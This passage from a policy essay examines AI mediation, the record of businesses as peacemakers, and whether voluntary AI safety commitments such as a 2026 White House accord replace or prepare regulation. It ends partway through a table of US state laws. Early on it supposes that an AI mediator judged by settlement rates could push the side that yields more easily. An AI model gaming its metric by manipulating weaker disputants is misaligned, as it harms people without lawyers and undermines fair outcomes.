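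Access can be unequal even when both sides use the same tool. A company with many disputes could run several versions of its case through a program like the Resolution Simulator and submit the one that did best. A small subcontractor with a single dispute is less likely to have the money or experience to do the same. Mathen and Sharma warn that powerful actors may use AI in peace processes to advance their own interests. A government with its own analysts would have a similar advantage over a rebel group.

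**Persuasion.** In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that leading AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in conversation. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This advantage is recent. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won only 51.2 per cent of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters.

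Persuasive skill can help a mediator convince an angry person that a fair offer is fair, but it could also win acceptance for an unfair one, especially from somebody without a lawyer. If a company judged its AI mediator by the share of cases it settled, the system could improve its score by putting pressure on whichever side gave way more easily. The June study tested persuasion, not mediation, so it shows that AI systems can persuade but not how often a mediator would misuse that ability. The Habermas Machine raises a milder version of the same concern. If several of its 32 candidate statements would be about equally popular, the system's choice among them may influence what the group comes to believe, and the participants never see most of the alternatives.

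### Human mediators have interests too

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that no human mediator would pass all these tests either. A private mediator may hope for more work from a large company that appears in many cases. Governments mediate to gain influence, and some arm one side. If disputants accept such mediators, it would be unreasonable to reject an AI system for not being perfectly neutral.

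Bias can even help a mediator. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, even if this is false, because both may then make concessions. Each side knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who favours the government would want it to stand firm if the rebels were weak, so the government can believe that mediator's warning that they are strong. When President Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, both countries knew that the United States was closer to Israel, and they still made peace.

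Kydd's argument is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect neutrality, but it depends on the parties knowing which way the mediator leans. Egypt's negotiators could allow for American sympathies because they knew what they were. Disputants who use an AI mediator may not know which model it runs on, what the company trained it to prefer or when an update changed its behaviour.

The scale of AI mediation also makes a small bias more serious. If 1,000 human mediators have different prejudices, some will favour landlords and others tenants, and a tenant who distrusts one can ask for another. If one model with a slight bias towards landlords handles all 1,000 cases, tenants as a group lose, and nobody could detect the bias from a single case. However, researchers can test a model on thousands of invented disputes in which only the names of the parties change, which they could not do with a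 human mediator. An organisation that offers AI mediation could publish such tests, name the model and its developer, and let either side ask for a person instead.

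## What companies have achieved as peacemakers in conflict zones

Companies have long lent their executives, money and contacts to peace efforts. The United Nations launched its Business for Peace programme in 2013, and about 130 firms from 37 countries had joined within a few years, according to *The business-peace nexus* (Schouten and Miklian, 2018). Its supporters argue that companies have a motive to help end wars because war is bad for most businesses. Frontier AI developers have no comparable record, so the nearest evidence comes from older industries such as mining, banking and coffee.

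### How a company might reduce violence

The literature on business and peace describes several ways in which a company could help, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Mechanism | How it should reduce violence | What would be good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | People with steady work have more to lose by joining an armed group | Violence falls more where companies hire than in similar places where they do not |
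| Back-channel contact | Enemies who cannot meet openly pass messages through an executive | Records or testimony that a message changed one side's position |
| Convening rivals | Parties that refuse each other's invitations accept one from a business group | Other invitations failed, and the parties explain why they accepted this one |
| Funding talks | Money pays for staff, travel and meeting places | Talks stall when the money runs out and resume when it returns |
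| Pressure on leaders | Leaders fear losing investment or political support | Leaders change course because of the pressure, and not for military or diplomatic reasons |

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), by the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, compares violence across nearly 1,000 Colombian municipalities. When the world price of coffee fell, violence rose most in coffee-growing areas, probably because lower wages made fighting more attractive. When the price of oil rose, violence increased in oil-producing areas, where armed groups had more money to seize. A growing industry can therefore reduce or increase violence, depending on who gets the money.

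In 2016, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan reported an experiment in Liberia. A charity offered farm training and supplies to high-risk men, most of them former fighters, chosen by lottery. More than a year later, these men spent about 20 per cent fewer hours on illicit work than those not chosen. This is good evidence that work can draw men away from crime, but the charity designed its programme for that purpose, whereas a company hires the workers it needs.

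Comparisons are much harder for the other mechanisms because each peace process happens only once. In 2001 and 2002, for example, the Confederation of Indian Industry feared losing foreign investment and lobbied India's government to avoid war with Pakistan. The two countries did not go to war, but both had nuclear weapons and the United States was urging restraint. Historians have to use the order of events and what the participants said to work out which of these pressures mattered.

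### South Africa's Consultative Business Movement

In the late 1980s a few white South African business leaders began meeting black political leaders whom the apartheid government had banned, jailed or driven into exile. They founded the Consultative Business Movement (CBM) in August 1988, at a workshop with about 40 people on each side. *Shared value as shared power* (Ganson, 2023) recounts that the organisers had held several hundred meetings beforehand and moved forward only when black leaders agreed. They also used their privileges, as when one businessman joined the legal team of opposition leaders on trial for treason so that he could meet them.

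These contacts proved useful in 1991, when political violence threatened to wreck the negotiations over the end of apartheid. The government tried to call a peace conference, but the liberation movements refused to attend because they thought the government was behind much of the violence. The CBM and the South African Council of Churches then brought the parties together. According to Fourie (2006), in *Local Business, Local Peace*, Archbishop Desmond Tutu and an executive of Barlow Rand, a large industrial company, chaired the first meeting, which was held at the company's offices. The talks led to the National Peace Accord of September 1991, which set up national, regional and local committees to contain the violence.

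The parties then asked the CBM to run the secretariat for the constitutional negotiations. When these stalled in 1992 over the powers of the regions, the CBM assembled a group of academics and foreign experts, and Fourie credits their report with shaping the final agreement. In April 1994 the Inkatha Freedom Party, which had a mainly Zulu following, was still refusing to take part in the first democratic election. Henry Kissinger and Lord Carrington flew in to mediate but left when the parties could not agree on what to mediate. Another member of their delegation stayed and, with the CBM's help, carried proposals between the leaders until Inkatha joined the election.

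The evidence that the CBM made a difference is strongest for the peace conference, because the government's own attempt had failed and the joint invitation succeeded. The churches may still have mattered more to the liberation movements than the businessmen did. The evidence is weaker for the secretariat, since Fourie accepts that other organisations could have done the administrative work. Inkatha also had its own reasons to give way, as it was about to be shut out of the new parliament and the agreement promised constitutional recognition for the Zulu king.

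The Consultative Business Movement (CBM) cannot explain why apartheid ended. By 1988 the government had faced years of strikes, protests, armed attacks and international sanctions, and most companies had done little to oppose it. In 1987 anti-apartheid activists arranged for 18 black leaders to meet white business leaders. Eighteen business leaders came to the briefing beforehand, but only six stayed for the meeting. The CBM had no more than 40 business members in 1989, and membership passed 100 only after the government lifted its ban on the African National Congress in 1990. Much of the business support was therefore a result of the political change rather than a cause.

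Hutchings (2017), in *The CBM in the Transition to a Democratic South Africa*, supposes that without business the peace process would still have happened, but later, with more difficulty and many more deaths. She admits that nobody can settle the question. She also works for the CBM's successor, and Fourie's co-author, Theuns Eloff, used to run the CBM, so the most favourable accounts come from insiders. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between mid-1990 and the election, many of them after the Accord. The peace committees may have prevented more deaths, but they did not stop the killing.

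The CBM merged into a more conventional business association in 1995. Companies did not respond to a request for money to continue the peace secretariat's work, and the local committees declined. By then the new government had adopted policies that favoured economic growth and the constitution protected property rights, so business had much of what it wanted. Ganson also gives a kinder explanation, that business leaders thought they should let the government govern now that it was elected.

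### Nepal's National Business Initiative

Nepali business leaders studied the South African example at a conference in 2003, seven years into a civil war between the government and Maoist rebels. A German aid agency and the peacebuilding charity International Alert supported the event (Seyle and Wang, 2019, *Private Sector Peacebuilding*). Fourteen business associations and companies founded the National Business Initiative in 2005. It campaigned for peace alongside civil society groups, and some of its members, particularly chambers of commerce, mediated between rival political groups.

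The war ended with a peace agreement in November 2006, when the business group was about a year old. Nepal's politics explain the agreement better than the group's work does. King Gyanendra had taken full control of the government in 2005, which pushed the main political parties and the Maoists into an alliance against him. Mass protests forced him to give up that control in April 2006, and the parties and the Maoists then negotiated the peace. Seyle and Wang call the causal link between the initiative and Nepal's later stability "hard to determine".

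The initiative did last longer than the CBM, and had 52 members by 2019. In 2013 it introduced a code of conduct to reduce corruption and unequal treatment, two of the Maoists' grievances. This could have helped keep the peace, but Seyle and Wang give no figures on whether members treated their workers better or had fewer violent disputes.

### The same negotiator in two Colombian peace talks

In 1999, Luis Carlos Villegas, the president of Colombia's most important business association, joined the government's side in peace talks with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group. He toured Europe with FARC leaders and got to know them. But the government then kept business representatives out of the key negotiations. The FARC also kidnapped Villegas's daughter and held her for three months. When the talks collapsed in 2002, disappointed business leaders backed Álvaro Uribe, a presidential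 candidate who promised a military crackdown.

Villegas returned as one of the government's chief negotiators when new talks began in 2012. He left after about a year to become ambassador in Washington, and the two sides reached a final agreement in 2016. By the time of these talks, Uribe's military campaign had greatly weakened the FARC, which had as few as 7,000 fighters, down from an estimated peak of 20,000. Villegas had also taken part in the earlier talks that failed, so the military situation probably mattered more than his contacts. Business leaders had helped to weaken the FARC by supporting the military campaign.

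### Security guards and minerals in Congo

Schouten and Miklian used interviews and earlier research to study two members of Business for Peace in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the security company G4S and the South Korean electronics company LG. G4S had about a fifth of the country's private security market. In the eastern city of Goma, aid organisations and other international bodies employed about 80 per cent of the 5,000 private guards.

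Congolese police officers usually accompany these guards for a fee. These officers are paid regularly and tend to respect the law, while other state security forces are the country's largest source of human-rights abuses. Foreign staff therefore live in well-protected compounds while the people outside remain unsafe. Schouten and Miklian call this "asymmetrical governance", in which international companies and missions receive the benefits, and local people suffer the effects of the conflict without knowing whom to hold responsible.

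They conclude that G4S and its clients greatly worsen security in Congo, but they did not compare crime or police abuse in places with and without private guards. The police had a bad record anyway, and the compounds would have needed guards even if G4S had never joined Business for Peace. The fieldwork is better evidence that a company can promote itself as a peacemaker without changing its business than that joining the programme caused harm.

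LG's products need tantalum, tin and gold, and armed groups controlled some of the Congolese mines that supplied these metals. LG asked its suppliers to identify the smelters they used and encourage them to join a certification scheme for minerals that do not finance conflict. Many suppliers were hard to reach, and LG concluded that it had "little leverage". The owner of one smelter told the researchers that buyers wanted certified minerals but would not pay more for them. AI developers are even further down the supply chain than LG, since they mostly buy or rent finished computers that contain the same metals.

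### Why most companies stay out

Stellenbosch Business School's *A Seat at the Table* summarises a two-year study of why companies seldom try to stop wars, even if war is bad for business. Researchers from South Africa, the United States and Norway prepared 11 case studies and discussed them at meetings in Bogotá, Dubai, Cape Town and Cambridge, Massachusetts. More than 200 people contributed, according to Mail & Guardian's *Businesses not always free to keep the peace* (2020). Nine of the cases were about particular companies or business groups, including the CBM, and the other two provided background. Ganson's *Business (not) for peace* lists the nine, four of which were in Colombia.

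One of the three obstacles the study found was the political economy, the ties between power and money that determine which companies survive. In most of these countries the government was a party to the conflict and controlled licences and contracts. Companies that opposed it had often closed or never opened, so those that remained were unlikely to challenge it.

Companies also have reasons to avoid peace work even when they want peace. Ganson (2019), in *Business (Not) for Peace*, describes a manager who quietly raised a human-rights concern with a government minister about the resettlement of communities for a fruit plantation. Inspectors shut his factory the next day, supposedly for health and safety violations. Peace can also cost companies money by bringing higher wages, stricter environmental rules and new competitors. In the earlier condition for voluntary supply, reprisals raise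 c, the cost of acting, and profits from weak rules lower b, the company's benefit.

Companies are also often bad at peacemaking. USB Management Review's *Why is the private sector in Africa less likely to support peaceful development?* (2020) explains that they study the profitability and political risk of an investment but rarely the causes of the conflict around it. Communities may distrust them because of past abuses. South African mining companies supported the CBM nationally while their own mines were centres of violence. Companies also tend to leave once they have what they want, which other participants may consider far too early. The CBM avoided some of these problems by employing independent staff whom both sides trusted.

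These obstacles are plausible and fit the South African and Colombian histories well. But the researchers chose their cases deliberately, so the study cannot show how common each obstacle is. Stellenbosch Business School concludes that companies can help establish peace, but that it happens less often and is much harder than enthusiastic policymakers suggest.

### Successful cases and missing comparisons

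Writers on business and peace tend to choose cases in which somebody made a notable effort, and they return to the same few. Suppose that business groups try to make peace in 100 conflicts and have no effect, but 30 of the conflicts end anyway. If researchers write about 20 of those 30 and only 5 of the other 70, 80 per cent of the published cases will look like successes. Readers could discover the mistake only by learning that 30 per cent of conflicts without business involvement also ended.

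Seyle and Wang found 39 possible cases and picked 12 to show a variety of companies and methods, but they warn that the 12 are not representative. Some well-known examples rested on little evidence. Several reviews praised a construction company for promoting peace in the Balkans, but all relied on one brief mention of its hiring practices in a report from 2000. Seyle and Wang could find no evidence that the company's hiring was meant to promote peace.

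Business groups may also do more than the records show. *The Business of Peace and the Politics of Inclusion* (Kaye, 2019) found that only 13.3 per cent of 889 peace agreements since 1990 mention a lawful business or business group. Such mentions are a poor measure of influence, since an executive who carries secret messages is unlikely to appear in the final text. Kaye's research on Yemen and Somaliland found business people acting as mediators and aid providers, but also as war profiteers and spoilers, roles that a study looking only for peacemakers would miss.

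GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, judged that evaluations in this field lack rigour and that many of the successful examples are old. This makes it hard to tell whether the companies' efforts caused any improvement.

The most recent large review, *Unlocking the Peace Premium* (Miklian, van Dorp and Katsos, December 2025), is more optimistic. The report, from a think tank at the London School of Economics, draws on dozens of case studies and finds that companies have helped to reduce violence, build trust between social groups and improve government, but only under certain conditions. For example, jobs help if they go to the people most likely to fight and if the company consults the community. A project that seems to favour one group can make a conflict worse.

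The review looked for "what works", which is a reasonable way to collect promising methods but cannot show how often they fail. Finance for Peace, an initiative that promotes investment in conflict-affected countries, commissioned it, and one of the review's stated aims is to encourage such investment. Miklian also co-wrote the critical study of Congo, so he is not naive about companies. The two works differ mainly because they address different questions.

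A company that plans to open sites in several districts could gather better evidence by surveying all of them first, then comparing those where it started early with those still waiting. Historians could compare the South African peace committees that had active business members with those that did not, although companies may have preferred to join committees in calmer areas.

### What carries over to AI developers

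There is no documented case of a frontier developer arranging a ceasefire or bringing armed enemies into negotiations. The experiments with AI mediators and the UN's consultations in Yemen and Libya tested software, so they provide little evidence about whether the company behind it would make a good peacemaker. The older cases only suggest what a developer would need to take on that role.

The CBM's members had mines, factories and banks that they could not move out of South Africa, so they would have suffered badly in a civil war. Most AI developers sell their services over the internet and would lose very little if war broke out in a poor country, so they have less reason to get involved. One exception is OpenAI, which announced in 2025 that it would help build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi and therefore has a reason to want peace in the Gulf. Such a stake also exposes a developer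 to reprisals, because a government that can close a data centre can punish its owner as easily as the minister punished the factory manager.

Local relationships are harder to acquire. The CBM needed hundreds of meetings before its founding workshop, and its staff knew the people they were dealing with. Few developers employ anyone with such contacts in a war zone. They do not have the history of forced labour and land disputes that made communities distrust mining companies, but that alone does not earn them trust. A developer would probably do better to fund an experienced organisation and lend it software, much as foreign donors supported the Nepali initiative.

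Both sides must also accept the company. The CBM held a middle position between the government and the ANC, partly because it had committed to majority rule while its members still had access to ministers. A developer could earn similar trust only through its conduct in a particular conflict, not through its skill in AI.

Willingness to stay may be AI developers' weakest point as mediators. Peace processes last for years, but developers often replace a model within a year or two. A new model may respond differently to the same delegates, and a company may close a free service that no longer suits its business. A contract could guarantee access to one version for a fixed period, which would at least keep the software from changing during the talks. The company could still lose interest afterwards, as South African business did in 1995.

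### Supplying an army and offering to mediate

G4S sold armed protection while promoting its commitment to peace. AI developers that work for armed forces would face a more serious conflict of roles if they offered to mediate. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US Defense Department was using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He was explaining why Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks.

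A rebel commander at war with an American ally would have good reason to refuse either company as a mediator. Anthropic's two restrictions would do little to reassure the commander, because intelligence analysis could help an enemy find the rebel troops without any autonomous weapon. The commander might also worry that what the rebels told the mediator would reach the company's military customer. There is no public evidence that a developer has passed on such information, but people whose lives depend on secrecy may refuse the mediator anyway.

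The president's order also shows how a government can put pressure on a supplier. A developer that relies on military contracts might hesitate to propose peace terms that its customer disliked. Companies in the *Seat at the Table* study were in a similar position because governments could withdraw their licences, but the pressure on the developer would come from its home country.

The United States brokered peace between Egypt and Israel despite its known sympathy for Israel, but it could offer both countries aid and security guarantees that no AI developer can match. Much of a developer's military work is also classified, so the parties to a conflict could not judge how far to discount its advice.

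The conflict of roles is less serious if the developer supplies only the tool and someone else mediates. A peace organisation could run a model with published weights on its own computers, so the developer would never receive the conversations. The parties would still have to decide whether to trust how the company had trained the model.

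## Whether private provision replaces public rules or prepares them

South Africa's Consultative Business Movement ran the secretariat for the talks that led to a new constitution, and business leaders largely stepped back once the country had an elected government. Private action does not always give way to public institutions as it did there. When an AI developer tests its models or hires an outside evaluator, it may help prepare for a law by producing methods and trained people that a regulator can use later. The same work may also take the place of a law if voters and legislators conclude that the companies are handling the problem and stop demanding one.

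Private ratings took the place of public rules in the American video-game industry. In 1994 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl proposed a federal commission on ratings for violent games. The industry set up its own ratings board that year, and Congress never passed the bill. California later banned the sale of violent games to children, but the Supreme Court struck that law down on free-speech grounds in 2011, reasoning partly that the industry's ratings already did most of what the state wanted. The voluntary ratings had therefore weakened both the legal and the political case for a public rule.

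The National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopted as law, is an example of preparation.

The order of events does not show whether a voluntary scheme replaced public regulation or prepared for it. A law that follows a scheme might have passed years earlier without it, and a legislature that passes no law might not have passed one anyway. Better evidence of replacement would be legislators who drop a bill and give the scheme as their reason, or an experiment in which people who learn about a scheme support regulation less than people who don't. Evidence of preparation would be a statute that copies the private rule, a regulator that hires the people who wrote it, or inspectors who use the scheme's tests.

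The same private scheme can prepare public rules and take the place of stricter ones. California, New York and Illinois wrote developers' voluntary safety frameworks into law. But those laws let each developer set its own thresholds, as the voluntary frameworks did, and some legislators may have accepted this when they would otherwise have held out for a government test before release.

Replacing public rules with private ones is also not always a loss. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite economic research in which self-regulation makes society better off because it costs less to run than a public rule. They add that the gain depends on companies changing what they do, and may be smaller than the gain from government regulation.

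### Experiments on support for regulation

According to *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025), one of the main criticisms of voluntary programmes is that they discourage mandatory rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran the best-known test of this criticism in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They suspected that companies could use modest voluntary rules to head off stricter public ones without lobbying.

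Researchers ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, a bird-conservation group, helped them reach the activists. The questions covered six environmental issues. The researchers varied whether companies had a voluntary programme, how demanding it was and how much of the industry had joined, then asked participants about their support for government regulation.

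Relatively modest programmes made ordinary voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The reaction of activists and officials is striking because they know more about the subject than ordinary voters and have more reason to suspect companies' motives.

The design isolates cause and effect well, because the groups differed only in what they had read, but it predicts politics less well. People answered soon after reading a short description, without hearing campaigners argue that the programme was weak. Answering a survey also has much smaller consequences for an official than voting against a bill.

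How much a drop in support matters also depends on the starting point. If a voluntary scheme cut support for a law by 10 percentage points, a law that 55 per cent of people favoured would lose its majority, while one that 86 per cent favoured would still have 76 per cent behind it. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of Americans wanted compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if AI then developed more slowly. So if voluntary promises have reduced public demand for AI rules, that demand is still high.

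Dana and Nadler found contrary evidence in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They tested whether companies' announcements that they were adopting a practice changed people's support for a law. People might think the companies had solved the problem, or they might realize for the first time that there was a problem that warranted a law. The announcements could increase support for legislation, although the effect varied with people's politics.

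These results conflict less than they seem to. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues studied laws much stricter than the voluntary programme. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, which helps a law requiring cage-free eggs from everyone, but the switch may hurt a law that would ban keeping hens indoors. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same people about both kinds of law, and the two teams studied different issues. If it is right, a voluntary promise of outside audits should make it easier to pass a law that requires outside audits and harder to pass one that lets a regulator block a model.

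### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Later White House statements name SpaceX, which owns xAI.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

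The official text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), contains four commitments. Each company promised to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
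2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and set safety standards together. They wrote that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps even if no one required them to.

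The accord has no penalties. The president called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a company could keep all of them without the public learning anything new.

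The commitments also had no deadlines for two months, until the White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

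The deadlines are useful because an outsider can check some of them, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract and then wait a year for the first report. The hiring deadline also requires little of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all worked with METR before the White House set any dates. It will be more informative to see which auditors Nvidia and xAI hire and what they let those auditors examine.

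### Supporters and critics of the accord

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the fullest case for the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he values the accord's flexibility and the fact that auditors do not need a government licence. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that reliable evaluations are still very difficult to build, which makes both features real advantages for now. A statute that fixed today's tests in detail could require companies to keep running them after they stopped being informative, and a strict licensing rule could exclude good evaluators from a field that has very few.

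Flexibility has a cost, though. If nobody licenses auditors, nobody can take a bad auditor's licence away.

Londoño also suggests that the accord may be more enforceable than it looks, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break public promises. American law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the commission has long used that law against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. If a developer falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, the commission would have a fairly simple case. It would have a much harder case against a company whose controls were merely less "robust" than the accord implies. The new deadlines make the promises more specific, which makes this kind of enforcement more plausible. Baker Botts reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Ferguson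 is also a vice chair of the president's task force, so whether he would sue a company for breaking the president's own accord depends on politics as much as on law.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Two months earlier, he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a White House plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, and both then signed the accord. One would expect this if companies use voluntary rules to avoid compulsory ones, but also if the executives sincerely believe that a voluntary scheme works better.

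Critics see the accord as a way for the government to avoid doing its job. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Baker Botts reports that other commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are and noted that they do not seem to cover the rest of the industry.

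Some evidence suggests that public oversight weakened. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. By the end of September, he was recommending that companies police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the accord as a decision that the United States will stay with self-regulation.

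But the accord is more likely a result of the president's opposition to regulation than a cause of it, since his administration had already rejected calls for a broad federal law several times. To replace public rules, the accord would have to turn members of Congress or voters against regulation, and so far there is little sign of that. In December, a panel divided in Washington's debate over state and federal AI law still agreed that AI needed more oversight. The findings of Malhotra and colleagues also suggest that the accord would be a fairly weak substitute for public rules, because the effect they found was strongest when a whole industry joined, and neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed this one.

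The evidence that the accord prepares public rules is equally thin. Its clause about future laws commits nobody to supporting one. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments to the White House also expected regulation to follow, and Congress has still not passed a general AI law. But one task in the accord, checking whether a developer's internal controls work, also appears in some form in the Illinois audit law and the main bill in Congress. Auditors who do that work in 2027 will be better at it by the time a law requires it. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by the beginning of February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October and just after the accord's last deadline. A recommendation to write the accord's commitments into law would be the first solid evidence that it is preparing public rules.

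### Regulatory markets

Some researchers want to combine private expertise with public authority from the start, so that nobody has to wait and see whether one gives way to the other. The most developed version is the "regulatory market" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants. It might require, for example, that a model's safeguards stop at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon.
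2. It licenses several private regulators that can show they know how to achieve this.
3. Every developer above a certain size must buy oversight from one of them but may choose which.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients, inspects them and penalises those that break the rules.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

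LawAI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* rejects most current versions of private regulation, but it credits private regulators with expertise and speed, which people also claim for private standards bodies. A private regulator can hire specialists at market salaries and rewrite its tests in a week.

The accord has nothing like steps 3 and 5. No company has to buy oversight, and no public body can stop an auditor from selling it. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also lack both steps, at least at first.

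The idea is most vulnerable at step 5. Regulatory markets appeal most to governments that do not understand the technology, yet those governments still have to know whether the private regulators are doing their job. Hadfield and Clark answer that checking a result is easier than writing the rules for achieving it. A transport ministry can count deaths caused by self-driving cars without knowing how to program one. This works for frequent harms. But if the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, the absence of catastrophes among a regulator's clients may be due to good regulation or just luck, so officials would have to judge the regulator's methods.

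This problem is worse for a country whose ministries employ nobody able to test a model. If it accepted private regulators licensed by another government, it would depend on checks designed for somewhere else, just as it would if it relied on foreign certificates. Such a country may have no realistic prospect of a law for private services to replace, so it matters more whether those services train anyone. Kenya's experience in the joint tests was not encouraging on this point.

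### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the White House for part of 2025, proposed a voluntary variant that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise and supervise private bodies, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages by injured people) when customers misused its models. LawAI adds that Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision and that the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

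The reward for certification, protection from liability, is meant to solve the free-rider problem. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages over customers' misuse of its models, and certification costs $20 million in fees and extra precautions. A developer that cared only about money would refuse certification if it brought no protection and accept it voluntarily if it brought full protection.

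Protecting developers from lawsuits removes one reason for them to be careful. A safeguard might cost $30 million a year and reduce the harm from misuse from $80 million to $40 million. A developer that had to compensate victims in full would install it, because it would pay $70 million with the safeguard (30 + 40) and $80 million without it. With complete protection from lawsuits, the developer would save $30 million by leaving the safeguard out. Unless the private body required the safeguard, the harm would double and the victims would get no compensation. If the body did require it, the harm would stay at $40 million, but the victims would still have to bear it.

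Partial protection can have the same result. If a certificate only halved the damages, the developer would pay $40 million without the safeguard and $50 million ($30 million + $20 million) with it, so it would still leave the safeguard out.

Defenders of the exchange can answer that lawsuits deter much less in practice than in this example. A victim may never find out which model helped a fraudster, or may be unable to prove that the fraudster needed its help. Court cases take years, and juries would set the standard for a technology that few jurors understand. In a catastrophe, the damages could far exceed everything the developer owned. If courts would rarely make developers pay, the public gives up little by promising not to sue, and it gains inspected precautions. The proposal therefore looks best for harms that lawsuits deter poorly, and worst for ordinary ones, such as a chatbot giving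 dangerous medical advice to someone who can identify the chatbot in court. A law could limit the protection from lawsuits to the first kind of harm.

### How competition changes what verifiers demand

Both proposals rely on competition among private bodies, which American laws and bills mostly call independent verification organisations (IVOs). Competition can improve these bodies' methods, as supporters expect, or make the bodies more lenient, as critics expect. An example shows what determines the outcome.

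Suppose that a strict verifier charges $10 million and finds faults that cost the developer another $20 million to fix. A lenient one charges $5 million and finds only $5 million worth of faults. The strict certificate therefore costs $30 million and the lenient one $10 million. If the law gives both certificates the same effect, events unfold as follows:

1. Developers choose the lenient verifier and save $20 million each.
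2. The strict verifier loses clients.
3. It relaxes its tests or goes out of business.
4. The strictest of the remaining verifiers now faces the same choice.

Credit-rating agencies went some way down this path before the financial crisis of 2008.

Now suppose that the government repeats some of the tests and withdraws the licence of any verifier it catches being lenient. All that verifier's certificates become void, which costs each of its clients $100 million in delayed sales and lost legal protection. If the chance of this is q, the expected cost of a lenient certificate is 10 + 100q million dollars. When q is greater than 0.2, a lenient certificate costs more than a strict one, so the lenient verifier loses clients. Strict verifiers can then compete only by finding the same faults faster or for less money, which is the kind of competition supporters have in mind.

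Customers could produce the same result without the government. If banks and hospitals gave a developer $25 million more business for holding the strict certificate, the certificate's net cost would fall from $30 million to $5 million, less than the cost of the lenient one. But customers would have to know which verifier was strict, and they would pay only for protection from harms that affect them.

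The number of verifiers matters much less than whether someone other than the developer can recognise and penalise a lenient one. A state that licensed five verifiers and never checked their work would probably get lower standards than a state that licensed one.

### American laws and bills

The states have moved ahead of Congress, and in different directions. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' comparison, which runs to October 2026.

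| Scheme | Status | Whom it binds | Who approves the verifier | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No developer; organisations that want to be IVOs must obtain a state designation by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Safety and risk, mainly of models |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | Not specified |
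| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, as a pilot | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | AI systems, against risk standards that the state sets |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody; the auditor must be competent and financially independent | Handling of catastrophic risk |
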